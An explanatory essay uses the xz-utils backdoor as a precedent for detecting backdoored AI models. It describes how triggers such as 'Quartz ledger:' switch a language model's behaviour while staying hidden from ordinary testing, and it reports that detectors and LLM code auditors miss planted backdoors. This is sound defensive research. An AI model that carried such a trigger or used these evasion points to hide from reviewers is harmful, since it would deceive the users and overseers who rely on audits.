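# The xz-utils backdoor as a precedent for detecting backdoored AI models from their weights

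## What a backdoor is in a program and in a neural network

A backdoor is a hidden function that someone deliberately plants in a program and that stays inactive until a condition they chose, called the trigger, occurs. For example, a login program might accept each user's own password but also accept a secret password that its author wrote into the code. The secret password is the trigger, and anyone who knows it can get into any account. Neural networks, the learned systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, can also have backdoors, which researchers often call "trojans".

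In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz-utils, a compression package present on most Linux systems, while investigating slow logins and memory errors. No reviewer of the code had spotted it. The word "backdoor" applies easily to neural networks too, but inspecting a network is quite different from inspecting a program, so it is harder to tell whether someone could find a backdoor in a network in a similar way, from some oddity in the numbers that make it up.

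### Programs

Source code is the text that programmers write and other programmers can read. Before a computer runs it, a compiler usually translates it into a compiled program, a file of machine instructions. Specialists can turn these instructions back into readable code, but the process is slow, and the comments and most of the names are lost in compilation.

A shared library is a compiled file of functions, such as compression functions, that many programs load when they run instead of each including its own copy. This saves space, but it also means that a tampered library affects programs whose authors never worked on the library.

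Open-source projects tend to publish their source code both in a public repository, which records every change line by line, and in a release archive (or tarball), which packages one version for others to download and build. The two should match, but nothing enforces this. The archive can contain a file that was never in the repository, so someone who reads every line of the repository may still not have read everything that gets compiled.

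### Neural networks

A neural network has no source code in this sense. A fairly short, generic program runs it, but its output depends on the weights (also called parameters), the numbers learned in training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a language model as "a long list of matrices of numbers".

The network processes its input in layers, and each layer is mostly multiplication and addition. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, 1 and 2, and produces two new ones. The first output has the weights 0.5 and −1, the second has 2 and 0.25:

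- first output: (0.5 × 1) + (−1 × 2) = −1.5
- second output: (2 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) = 2.5

Many networks then replace negative results with 0, so this layer passes 0 and 2.5 to the next one, which has its own weights. The toy layer has four weights, while a small language model has a few hundred million. The language model's input is text, which the software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts to numbers.

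Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Developers often fine-tune a finished network, which means training it a little further on a narrower task.

The same toy layer shows why a backdoor can go unnoticed in the weights. If we add a third input that is always 0 in ordinary use and give it a weight of 50 in the second output, that output stays at 2.5, since 50 × 0 is 0. Ordinary testing can't distinguish this layer from one whose extra weight is 0. When the third input is 1, the output jumps to 52.5. The layer performs the same number of multiplications either way. Real backdoors are harder to see than a single 50 among small numbers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme,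 describes them as changes to weights across various layers.

### What a trigger does to a model

Khilar's worked example is a small language model that answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. The backdoored version does the same unless the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, so its ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase. With the phrase, it repeats whatever the user suggested. For example, if the user then asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Quito.

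Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the idea formally. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y from input x, and T for the trigger. A backdoored model then follows the rule

p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains T, and b(y | x) if it does not,

where b is the model's baseline behaviour and t is the behaviour the planter wanted.

The login program with the secret password fits much the same rule, except that the password must match exactly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that triggers in language models often work even when they are partial or corrupted. In one very small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

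Someone who has only the model cannot easily tell whether a flaw was put there "on purpose", as the definition requires. A network that consistently gets one category of input wrong may have a backdoor, or it may be badly trained. Reese and colleagues report that this ambiguity produced false alarms (clean models flagged as backdoored) throughout TrojAI. Clean networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has optimised after training to cause an error, and from the outside these failures look much like the effect of a trigger.

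### A downloaded model is code as well as weights

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. Microsoft divides a language model into the weights and the code that runs them, and warns that an attacker can tamper with either.

Harmful code can arrive in Python files bundled with a model or in the weight file itself. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes how the Python files in some model repositories run with full system privileges if the user loads the model with a setting that trusts remote code. Weight files saved in pickle, a long-established Python format, store a model as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can call almost any function on the user's computer, including one that runs system commands.

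A newer format, SafeTensors, stores only the weight values. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a SafeTensors file as a short header followed by raw numbers. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, now uses the format by default. But in March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

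Ordinary security tools suit this part of the problem. A scanner can list the functions that a pickle file calls and flag the suspicious ones, and a programmer can read the Python files, although Hugging Face has more than 2.1 million models, too many to check by hand. These methods don't detect backdoors in the weights. A SafeTensors file holding a backdoored model contains no malicious code, so a malware scanner correctly passes it.

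The architecture, which specifies the network's layers and how they connect, is a case in between. An attacker can hide a function there too, but Reese and colleagues consider this fairly easy to discover, because most networks follow well-known published designs and a buyer can check the network definition against them. The buyer cannot check the values of the weights this way.

So far, attacks on real users have come through the code. The malicious models that researchers found in public repositories ran harmful code when loaded and did not rely on hidden triggers, and TrojAI found no coordinated attack in its experiments with repository models. Almost everything known about detecting backdoored models therefore comes from models that researchers backdoored themselves.

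### Reading, comparing, running

An investigator can read a suspect program or model, compare it with a trusted copy, or run it and watch what it does.

An analyst can look for a backdoor in a program by reading its source code, or its machine instructions if there is no source. The equivalent for a model is weight analysis, which means looking for a backdoor in the weights without running the model. Analysts do this by computing statistics over the weights rather than by eye, and they often need a reference set, a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored, to learn which values are suspicious.

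A trusted copy is a version of the same program or model that the investigator believes to be unaltered. With programs, the investigator can check whether two files match exactly, and standard tools will list the lines that differ. With models, the investigator subtracts the trusted weights from the suspect ones. If a weight in the toy layer is 0.25 in the trusted copy and 0.75 in the suspect, the difference is 0.5, and repeating this for every weight shows exactly how a fine-tune changed the model. But Khilar points out that most of that difference comes from training on the ordinary task, so the investigator still has to find the part that comes from the backdoor. Many models have no trusted copy, and subtracting the weights of a separately trained clean model is of little use, because networks that start training from different random values end up with very different weights.

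An investigator can run a program and watch its output, speed, memory use and the connections it opens, or run a model and examine its outputs and the intermediate numbers that pass between its layers. But the backdoor does nothing without the trigger. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", breaks into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows nearly six billion billion four-token sequences, too many for blind guessing to work. Researchers instead use trigger inversion, a search for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave as a trigger would.

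An investigator who has a model's weights can run the model as well as analyse the weights directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask what an investigator can tell from the model files alone, and their method involves running the model.

A detection signal is any observable difference between a backdoored program or model and a clean one, however the investigator found it. Some signals are side effects that the planter did not intend, such as the slow logins that Freund investigated.

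### Two scores

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which it produces its intended output. If testers put "Quartz ledger:" before 200 questions and the model repeats the user's wrong suggestion in 190 of them, the rate is 0.95. Khilar reports this rate alongside clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions the model answers correctly, which was about 0.88 for the models in that study. The model's owner would easily notice a backdoor that lowered clean accuracy.

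A detector's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one.

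TrojAI adopted AUC after problems with another measure, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong answers very heavily, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting how confident their detectors' scores were. AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

That is also its weakness for anyone who has to act on the result, because ranking models doesn't set a cut-off. If the user of the detector above flags every model scoring over 0.45, they will catch two of the three backdoored models and raise one false alarm. The share of models with backdoors also matters. It was about half in TrojAI's tests and is presumably far smaller in a public repository. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of 2.1 million clean models would raise 21,000 false alarms.

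### Three senses of "precedent"

Calling xz-utils a precedent for neural networks can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that someone can catch a hidden backdoor that no reviewer found. The xz-utils case proves this for software, and one good example would prove it for models.

A stronger claim is that a backdoored model would have side effects similar to those Freund came across, either in its weights or in the way it runs. Supporting this claim requires measurements on clean and backdoored models, and some reason to think that a function hidden in weights would leave such traces. The claim could be false even if the modest one is true of models, because a detector might work well on them by picking up something unlike a slow login.

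The strongest claim is that defenders can rely on such signals, so that a clean result is a reason to trust a model. This would require most backdoored models to have the signals, even when the attacker tried to avoid them, and somebody to be looking for them. One success is weak evidence for this claim because it doesn't show how many backdoors go undetected. That number is unknown for real software, but researchers who plant backdoors in models themselves know which models have one, so they can count the misses.

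## The xz-utils backdoor: how it was hidden and how it was found

Xz-utils compresses files, but the attacker who planted the backdoor was after a different program, the OpenSSH server (sshd), which administrators use to log in to Linux machines over a network. Xz-utils includes a shared library called liblzma, and on several Linux distributions the login server loads this library although it has no need to compress anything. (A distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is a version of Linux that collects software from many separate "upstream" projects and packages it for its users.)

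The backdoor checked the start of each ssh connection for a hidden command. As Cox (2024) explains in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the attacker could use the backdoor to run anything on the machine without logging in. The command had to be signed with the attacker's private key, so nobody else could trigger the backdoor, even by accident.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the software alone as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project their first patch (a proposed change), which added a harmless settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Cox considers them fine even in retrospect.

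In April 2022, an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. An account called Dennis Ens joined in a month later. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens sympathized and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes made for this purpose, because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

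By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan was making changes directly to the repository. In January 2023, Collin published his last release before the attack, and in March Jia Tan published the next one, 5.4.2.

Some events in 2023 look like preparation only in hindsight. Jia Tan became the contact for bugs found by oss-fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. In June, an account called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that picks the fastest version of a checksum function when the library starts, and the backdoor later used this feature to take control. In July, Jia Tan switched the feature off in the oss-fuzz tests, saying it was incompatible with one of the testing tools. Cox points out that either change could have been innocent on its own.

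### Who was behind the account

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. In July 2026, FOSS Force (2026) and *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, still described the person or group as unknown.

Most of the amateur detective work relied on the times recorded with Jia Tan's changes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) rejected a popular theory that these times indicated a time zone two or three hours ahead of UTC. In its graph, the working day began at noon UTC (8 a.m. on the US east coast in summer), but the pattern didn't shift when American clocks changed. A handful of changes near the end, including the two backdoored releases, came at odd hours, so a second person may have been using the account. But anyone can alter these times before publishing a change, so they are poor evidence. The analyses were also error-prone. Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is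 Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, quotes another participant who had just found a mistake in his own analysis.

Jia Tan could also have been a genuine maintainer whose computer someone else had taken over. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the public report of the discovery, thought this less likely because the account had spent weeks on several mailing lists discussing supposed fixes for the backdoor's side effects.

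### Where the code was

The backdoor came in two parts, and neither did anything without the other.

The larger part was compiled code, which Jia Tan added to the public repository on 23 February 2024, disguised as two test files. A compression project needs many strange and damaged files to test how its software handles them. According to a note written in the xz repository long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the test files had been made by hand and there was no better "source code" for them. Anyone who opened the new files would therefore have expected to see meaningless data. Freund later noticed that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used them, which was odd for test files.

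The smaller part was an altered build script that existed only in the release archive. Jia Tan published it with version 5.6.0 on 24 February. A project also adds many harmless scripts of this type when it makes its archive, so an extra one wasn't suspicious in itself. When someone built the software from the archive, the script recovered the code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma.

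Collin writes on the project's website that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, since Jia Tan was a maintainer of the project. Collin left the two test files in the repository's history after the clean-up because they are harmless without the script.

The script inserted the code only when the build was for 64-bit x86 Linux machines and was part of making a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format that Fedora and Red Hat use). Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A programmer who downloaded the archive and built it normally got a library without the backdoor.

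The code in liblzma still had to reach the login server, OpenSSH. The version that OpenSSH's developers publish doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify it to tell systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, when the server is ready. The modified server loads a library called libsystemd, which in turn loads liblzma. All three share the same memory, so code in a compression library could change how the login server checked people's keys. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't make this modification, so the backdoor could not reach their login servers.

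### The valgrind errors

Within days, the backdoor began triggering error reports from valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory as it runs and reports mistakes such as writing to a place the program shouldn't touch. The hidden code relied on a particular layout of the stack, the working memory of the functions currently running, and the errors appeared in some configurations where the layout was different.

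Freund ran into these errors a month before the discovery. He works at Microsoft on the database PostgreSQL and runs automated tests of it under valgrind. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he recalled that a test started failing on about 27 February, which is consistent with Debian adding xz 5.6.0 to its unstable version the day before. He tried to find the cause but didn't have time to make sense of the disguised build process, so he set valgrind to ignore the error and hoped the next version of xz would fix it.

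Developers at Fedora got further. Jones (2024), a Red Hat engineer, told a Fedora mailing list that they had put 5.6.0 into the upcoming Fedora 40 at the request of "the xz author", expecting it to be a safe change. On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of the roughly 1,000 tests in a performance-monitoring project had started to fail. Jones first ran valgrind on some of xz's own tests and found nothing wrong. Later that day he reproduced the error with a program that only loaded liblzma. Valgrind reported 112 errors in that program, and its output included a function in liblzma that Cox identifies as the entry point to the backdoor.

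Within a day, an experienced engineer working in public could reproduce an illegal memory write at will and knew which function led to it. He treated it as a bug, as almost anyone would have. He stopped the errors by turning off the feature that chooses a checksum function at startup, but kept the report open because he didn't understand the cause.

On 8 March, Jia Tan published a change that falsely claimed to fix the valgrind problem. Cox calls this change a misdirection, "but an effective one". The real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files that contained the hidden code. The stated reason was that nobody else could regenerate the random data in the originals, whereas the new files would be reproducible. Version 5.6.1, released the same day, contained the altered backdoor. Jones wrote under the bug report that this version fixed the problem, and the report was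 closed about two hours later, when Fedora's update system released the new package.

After the disclosure, another developer, Mark Wielaard, looked back at the 8 March change and wrote under the bug report that it sounded "somewhat plausible" and that he doubted he would have spotted the deception. He thought the error should have looked strange, though, because there was no good reason for it to appear only under valgrind. But valgrind has a known problem with the startup feature involved, so blaming the tool wasn't unreasonable.

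Gentoo users had also been reporting crashes since 24 February, and Cox attributes them to a genuine mistake in the new startup feature, not to the backdoor. A developer who followed up every complaint about xz 5.6.0 that month would have found ordinary errors as well as the backdoor's side effects.

### An idle machine that wasn't idle

Freund came across the problem for the second time while measuring a change to PostgreSQL. He was looking for a tiny difference in speed, so he needed an otherwise idle machine. But the login server occasionally used the processor heavily for 500 to 700 milliseconds.

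The machine was reachable from the internet, so strangers' computers were constantly trying to log in to it. These attempts were no more frequent than usual. They failed immediately because the usernames were wrong, and should have used almost no processor time.

He ran a profiler, which records which functions a program spends its time in. Most of the time was going into liblzma, but the profiler couldn't identify the function responsible. That was also odd, because he had installed the files that let a profiler match code to function names. He considered some innocent explanations, such as having missed one of these files, but none fitted. He then remembered the valgrind error from a few weeks earlier, according to his comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024), an article on the Linux news site LWN.

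The backdoor was difficult to study. A rebuilt library contained it only some of the time. The backdoor also switched itself off when it detected certain debugging tools, or when Freund started the login server from an ordinary command line instead of through systemd. He eventually worked out which settings kept it active.

This is where the famous half-second comes in. Freund's report gives the time for a login attempt with a username that doesn't exist:

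- with the clean library: 0.299 seconds
- with the backdoored library: 0.807 seconds

The difference is 0.508 seconds. The ssh client, the program on the user's side, used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so it spent the extra half-second waiting for the server.

He soon found an even simpler test that needed no login. On the same machine, the server program took about half a second to print its help text with the backdoor active and about a hundredth of a second with it switched off. This let him check almost immediately after each change to the settings whether the backdoor was running, without attaching a debugger that might make it shut off.

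### What took half a second

When a program starts, it needs the memory addresses of the functions it uses from shared libraries. A system component called the dynamic linker looks up these addresses in each library's symbol table, which lists the library's functions and their locations.

The backdoor also needed to find functions, including some in libraries it had no legitimate connection with. Freund's trace showed it reading through the symbol tables in memory itself, which he identified as the slow step. This search ran as the program started, before anyone had entered a password. OpenSSH starts a fresh copy of its server for each incoming connection, so the search slowed every login attempt, including failed ones. Strangers guessing usernames unknowingly exposed the backdoor to Freund by repeatedly triggering this delay.

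The delay therefore came from the backdoor's search for what it needed, not from its purpose of letting the attacker in, which would have taken very little computation. The attacker could presumably have written a faster search, and Freund suspects they were in a hurry. The search slowed the processor by giving it extra instructions to carry out, which changing a weight in a neural network doesn't do.

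### From suspicion to proof

Nothing so far proved that there was a backdoor. When a library is slow, the cause is usually innocent, and Freund told the podcast that he didn't think of a backdoor at first. He would find something strange, come up with an explanation, and then find the next strange thing. He no longer remembers the exact order, since much of this happened late at night.

Freund got part of the proof by tracing execution. Intel processors can record the path they take through a program, so he recorded it with the backdoor active and inactive and looked for the point where the paths diverged. He then used a debugger to stop the program shortly before that point and step onwards. The recordings showed that when a user logged in with a key, a call meant for the cryptography library went first to code inside liblzma, a compression library with no legitimate reason to intercept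 it.

The other part came from the build process, where Freund saw the system compile the same file more than once and replace it with different contents. One compiled file was about 50 kilobytes larger than before. Compilers normally produce nearly the same output from the same input, so he took this as a clear sign that something bad was going on.

At first he wrongly assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, because liblzma was clean when he built it from the public repository. He then found the altered script in the archive that the xz project itself had published. This meant that the problem affected every distribution that had used the archive, and that the project's own maintainer was a suspect.

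Reading the script settled the question of intent, because nobody accidentally writes a disguised script that extracts compiled code from a fake test file and inserts it only into official packages. A memory error or a slow startup alone could have been an accident. Investigators of neural networks rarely get evidence this clear, as TrojAI's false alarms on badly trained but clean models showed.

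Freund wrote in his report that he was not a security researcher and had not yet worked out what the hidden code checked before letting someone in. He thought it likely that the code allowed some form of unauthorised access, given its position in the login process, and he advised people to upgrade immediately. He had established that there was a backdoor before anyone had found its trigger. Florian Weimer, another engineer, was the first to isolate the injected code, and others continued the analysis.

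According to *Understanding Red Hat's Response to the XZ Security Incident* (Red Hat, 2024), Freund first messaged Debian's security team on Wednesday 27 March, while Cox's timeline puts the private warnings on the 28th. Debian passed the message to Red Hat, and 48 organisations eventually took part in the confidential work. Red Hat's staff looked up the injected file in VirusTotal, a large database of known malware, and found no match. Freund published his report on a security mailing list on Friday 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

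### Did slow logins catch the backdoor?

In the popular account, an engineer noticed that his logins were taking half a second too long and kept investigating. Mastronardi's book takes its title from this story. TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor* quotes a developer who wondered how long the backdoor would have gone undetected if its code had been faster.

Freund first noticed the processor use, then the missing function names. He measured the half-second login delay later, to tell whether the backdoor was active. He hadn't noticed any delay when logging in, and he has called the story that it made him start looking a myth.

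The popular version is still partly right, because a performance problem did lead to the discovery. The processor use and the login delay had the same cause, the symbol-table search, and Freund wrote in his report that this slow step made him look into the issue. Without it there would have been no second investigation, or at least not that month.

The performance problem prompted Freund's second attempt, but he found the backdoor by continuing until he had traced the execution and read the build script. The earlier valgrind errors were in some ways a better clue, because they pointed directly at the right function. Several people saw them, but Jones made them go away and moved on, and so did Freund the first time. "With the same set of skills, I didn't find it the first time," Freund said. He also doubts that he would have succeeded the second time if the earlier failure hadn't already made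 him suspicious of the library.

### How much was luck

Freund wrote on the day of the report that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", and the details bear this out.

Andres Freund found the backdoor while running Debian's unstable version, which receives new software weeks or months before most users do. He needed a quiet machine, without even a graphical desktop running, and said that an open web browser would have hidden the extra load on most systems. He had also turned off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor. This gave him steadier measurements and made the bursts of activity last longer. His workstation was powerful, but its individual cores were somewhat slower than a modern laptop's, and he thinks the bursts might have been harder to see on a laptop.

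It was also luck that Freund saw the valgrind error. A comment in the discussion thread *Don't forget all of this was discovered* paraphrases a post in which Freund said the error appeared only because of a build setting, and that he no longer remembered why he had chosen it. He also happened to test under valgrind while Debian was still using 5.6.0. Jia Tan tried to remove these errors in 5.6.1, so if Freund had begun testing a few weeks later, he might never have seen the errors he later remembered.

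Luck also came from people who were trying to improve security in general and knew nothing of the attack. In late January a developer publicly mentioned the idea that libsystemd should stop loading liblzma at startup, then proposed it on 29 February as one of several changes to reduce the number of libraries libsystemd depends on. The change would have cut the link between liblzma and the login server, and the systemd project accepted it on 5 March. Freund thinks the attacker may have seen that the opportunity would soon be gone and released the backdoor while it was still slow. The dates are consistent with this, but nobody can confirm it without knowing who the attacker was. If he is right, the backdoor was slow partly because the attacker was rushing to release it before the change took effect.

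The luckiest thing for everyone else was that few systems had the backdoored versions by then. They had reached Debian's unstable and testing versions and pre-release builds of Fedora 40, among others, but not the stable releases that most servers run. Red Hat found no sign of further tampering on the affected systems, and more than two years later FOSS Force reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. Discovery a few months later would have been much worse, because software in the testing versions normally moves into stable ones. Hans Jansen had reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Debian did so two days later. On 28 March, when the private investigation was already under way, Jia Tan filed a request for Ubuntu to adopt it too.

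## Whether code review or a rebuild would have caught the xz-utils backdoor

Freund got a clean library when he built liblzma from the public repository and a backdoored one when he built it from the release archive. Anyone could have made the same comparison in the 34 days before the disclosure, but apparently nobody did.

The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen later audited the package and asked why no distribution had noticed anything odd when it imported the new versions. In its introduction to an interview about the audit, the podcast Open Source Security (2025) called the attack nearly impossible to detect. That is a fair description for someone reading the repository, but it overstates the difficulty of detecting the attack by comparing builds.

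### Reading the public repository

A reviewer of the repository would have had to read through many harmless commits (recorded changes to the project). *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analysed 1,020 commits and found only eight to be malicious. Jia Tan had mostly contributed documentation and translations.

A reviewer couldn't realistically have read the compiled code in the fake test files, but could have asked where the files came from and why no test used them. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that projects store the commands that generate their test files instead of the files themselves, because reviewers can read commands. To do this, the xz project would have needed to redo its handmade test files or allow exceptions for them.

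At least one harmful change was ordinary text. On 26 February 2024, an edit to a build file sabotaged xz's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. A careful reader could have caught the edit but would probably have taken it for a mistake, and fixing it wouldn't have exposed the code in the test files.

Lins and colleagues also discuss requiring a second person to approve each change. In xz that person would have been Lasse Collin, who was short of time and trusted Jia Tan. In November 2021, the developers of another project, libarchive, accepted a patch from the same account that replaced a text-printing function with a less secure one, although Lins and colleagues don't know whether this was connected to the xz attack. In 2023, Jia Tan asked to switch off a feature in the oss-fuzz tests, and an automated check labelled the request "ready to merge" because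 it came from a listed maintainer of xz.

Code review worked after the disclosure, when Collin went through almost three years of Jia Tan's commits. By then he knew whose changes to distrust and roughly what the backdoor did. Przymus and Durieux doubt that a reviewer could have told Jia Tan apart from an enthusiastic volunteer before the disclosure.

### Why a reproducible build wasn't enough

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source twice under the same conditions gives exactly the same file. Users can then compile the published source themselves and check whether the result matches the package their distribution supplies. A mismatch suggests someone has tampered with the package or the machine that built it.

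The backdoored xz package would have passed a reproducible-build check. Debian built it from the altered archive, so anyone who repeated Debian's build would have got the same backdoored library. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. It checks the step from the archive to the compiled library, and Jia Tan had attacked the earlier step, from the repository to the archive.

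Distributions could build directly from the repository instead of the archive, but they do this for few packages. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers couldn't identify the exact origin of the code for 9 others, and the rest used archives that the developers published separately. Some projects, such as the Postfix mail server, had no public repository to build from.

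A project can also make its release archive reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare the result with the published archive. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) reports that PostgreSQL does this. But each project has to adopt the practice, and a malicious maintainer has no reason to.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

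Even if an archive is not reproducible, a packager can use standard tools to list how it differs from the repository. In the Debian mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Antonio Russo reported usually doing this when packaging software.

Release archives are hard to check against their repositories because many of the differences are harmless. Kekäläinen (2025), in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, found that xz's archive contains version information and many ready-made configuration files that aren't in the repository. The blog post *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) lists poor auditing of these differences among the factors that enabled the attack, but describes auditing a whole distribution's archives as "hard and boring work for humans". Someone proposed an automatic comparison for NixOS, another Linux distribution. Malka, a NixOS developer,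 thinks this wouldn't work in practice because maintainers often have good reasons to add files to the archive.

A much narrower comparison, between the standard build script that Jia Tan altered and its original, might have caught the backdoor. Malka's article shows the difference, which is fewer than 30 new or changed lines. Malka warns that they may look benign to an untrained reader, but an expert reading only those lines would have had a decent chance of asking what they were for. Before the disclosure, though, nobody had a reason to pick out that script from all the other extra files.

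### Building the library twice

Malka proposes comparing the compiled libraries instead of the source files. The extra files in an archive that hasn't been tampered with shouldn't affect the finished library. So if xz builds reproducibly, building from the archive and from the repository should produce identical copies of liblzma, and any difference needs an explanation.

NixOS couldn't build its first copy of xz from the repository. It needs xz very early, when it is assembling its basic tools, and some of the tools for building from the repository depend on xz. Malka therefore proposes still building xz from the archive first, then rebuilding it from the repository once those tools exist and comparing the results.

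Malka tried this three times:

- With a clean version of xz, the two libraries were identical.
- With the backdoored version 5.6.1, built as NixOS normally builds it, they were also identical.
- With the same backdoored version, but with a setting changed so that the build looked like an RPM package, they differed. The library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository 210.

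The second result shows the method's main weakness. The backdoor installed itself only in Debian and RPM package builds, so the comparison correctly found the NixOS library clean and would have raised no alarm about the malicious archive. Malka admits this in a footnote and calls the article's title "a little bit catchy". To catch the backdoor, someone would have had to run the comparison on a Debian or Fedora build, where it would presumably have worked.

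On the day of the disclosure, two people made a similar comparison for Arch Linux in the replies to Freund's report. Alexander Patrakov found that two Arch packages of version 5.6.1 contained identical machine code, and pointed out that either both had the backdoor or neither did. Rein Fernhout confirmed that the code was identical and added that Arch had built only the first package from the release archive. Patrakov concluded that neither package had the backdoor, because Arch's builds didn't meet the conditions in the attacker's script.

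Malka also checked how often the method would be usable by rebuilding NixOS's basic tools as they stood at 17 points between 2017 and 2023. Xz was reproducible every time. In 12 of the 17 cases, one or two other packages were not reproducible, so the method would raise false alarms on those packages. The method relies on the first copy of xz not interfering with the second build, which Malka considers a safe assumption because such an attack would be extremely complex.

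A more serious objection is that the attacker could have adapted. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, Jia Tan would have put the missing part of the backdoor there too. Both builds would then have contained the backdoor and matched, so detection would have depended on someone reading the script and recognising it as malicious. Another developer replied that more people now build and test from the repository, which might have made some difference.

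### GPT-5 and the compiled library

Language models can now do some of this reading, even without source code. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) compared a compiled copy of liblzma from the clean version 5.4.7 with one from the backdoored version 5.6.0.

An analysis tool first matched the functions in the two files and discarded the unchanged ones, leaving 79. A language model then summarised each one and scored it from 0 to 10 for how sensitive its behaviour was, for example whether it read passwords or opened network connections. Finally, a model was given the five highest-scoring functions and asked to label the update malicious or benign.

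The researchers used GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, and had each model judge the other's summaries as well as its own:

| Summaries from | GPT-5's verdict | GPT-5 mini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | malicious | malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | malicious | benign |

Both models ranked injected functions among the top five, so even GPT-5 mini narrowed the search correctly, though its final verdict on its own summaries was wrong.

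GPT-5's training data may have helped it reach its verdicts. The xz-utils backdoor had been famous for more than a year, and GPT-5's summaries mention liblzma by name, although the compiled files no longer contained function names. Training data about a backdoor in liblzma might make a model quicker to call a strange function in that library malicious. However, the summaries describe specific oddities, such as an unchecked write to a calculated memory address, and GPT-5 mini still got one verdict wrong, although its training data presumably covered the incident too. Running the same test on a clean build of 5.6.0, or hiding the library's name, would help show how much GPT-5 relied on memory rather than analysis. Udeshi and colleagues report neither test for xz.

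Their larger benchmark is less exposed to this problem. They took 98 updates to six open-source programs and made four versions of each, one clean and three with different malware added. With the settings used for xz, GPT-5 mini caught 58% of the malicious updates (a recall of 0.58), and 96% of the updates it flagged were malicious (a precision of 0.96). The precision is inflated because three quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The figures imply about seven false alarms among the 98 clean updates. Giving the model the program's list of changes raised recall to 0.64 and precision to 0.98. The researchers didn't run GPT-5 on the full benchmark because of the cost.

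### Reviewers of code shipped with AI models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether reviewers could find backdoors in the Python code that comes with a model. Neither backdoor had an earlier reputation that could have helped.

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted code that makes a model memorise secrets from its user's training data so that the attacker can retrieve them later. They had Gemini 3 Pro audit the project 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol audit it 10 times. None of the 30 audits identified the backdoor, and the models described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. Four standard security scanners also raised no alerts.

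This result is worse than GPT-5's on xz, even though GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model and had readable source code. But all 30 audits covered the same project, so they show that these models consistently missed one backdoor, not how often they would miss backdoors in general. The researchers had also designed the code to escape notice, and they acknowledge that a person who traced how data moves through it might find the backdoor.

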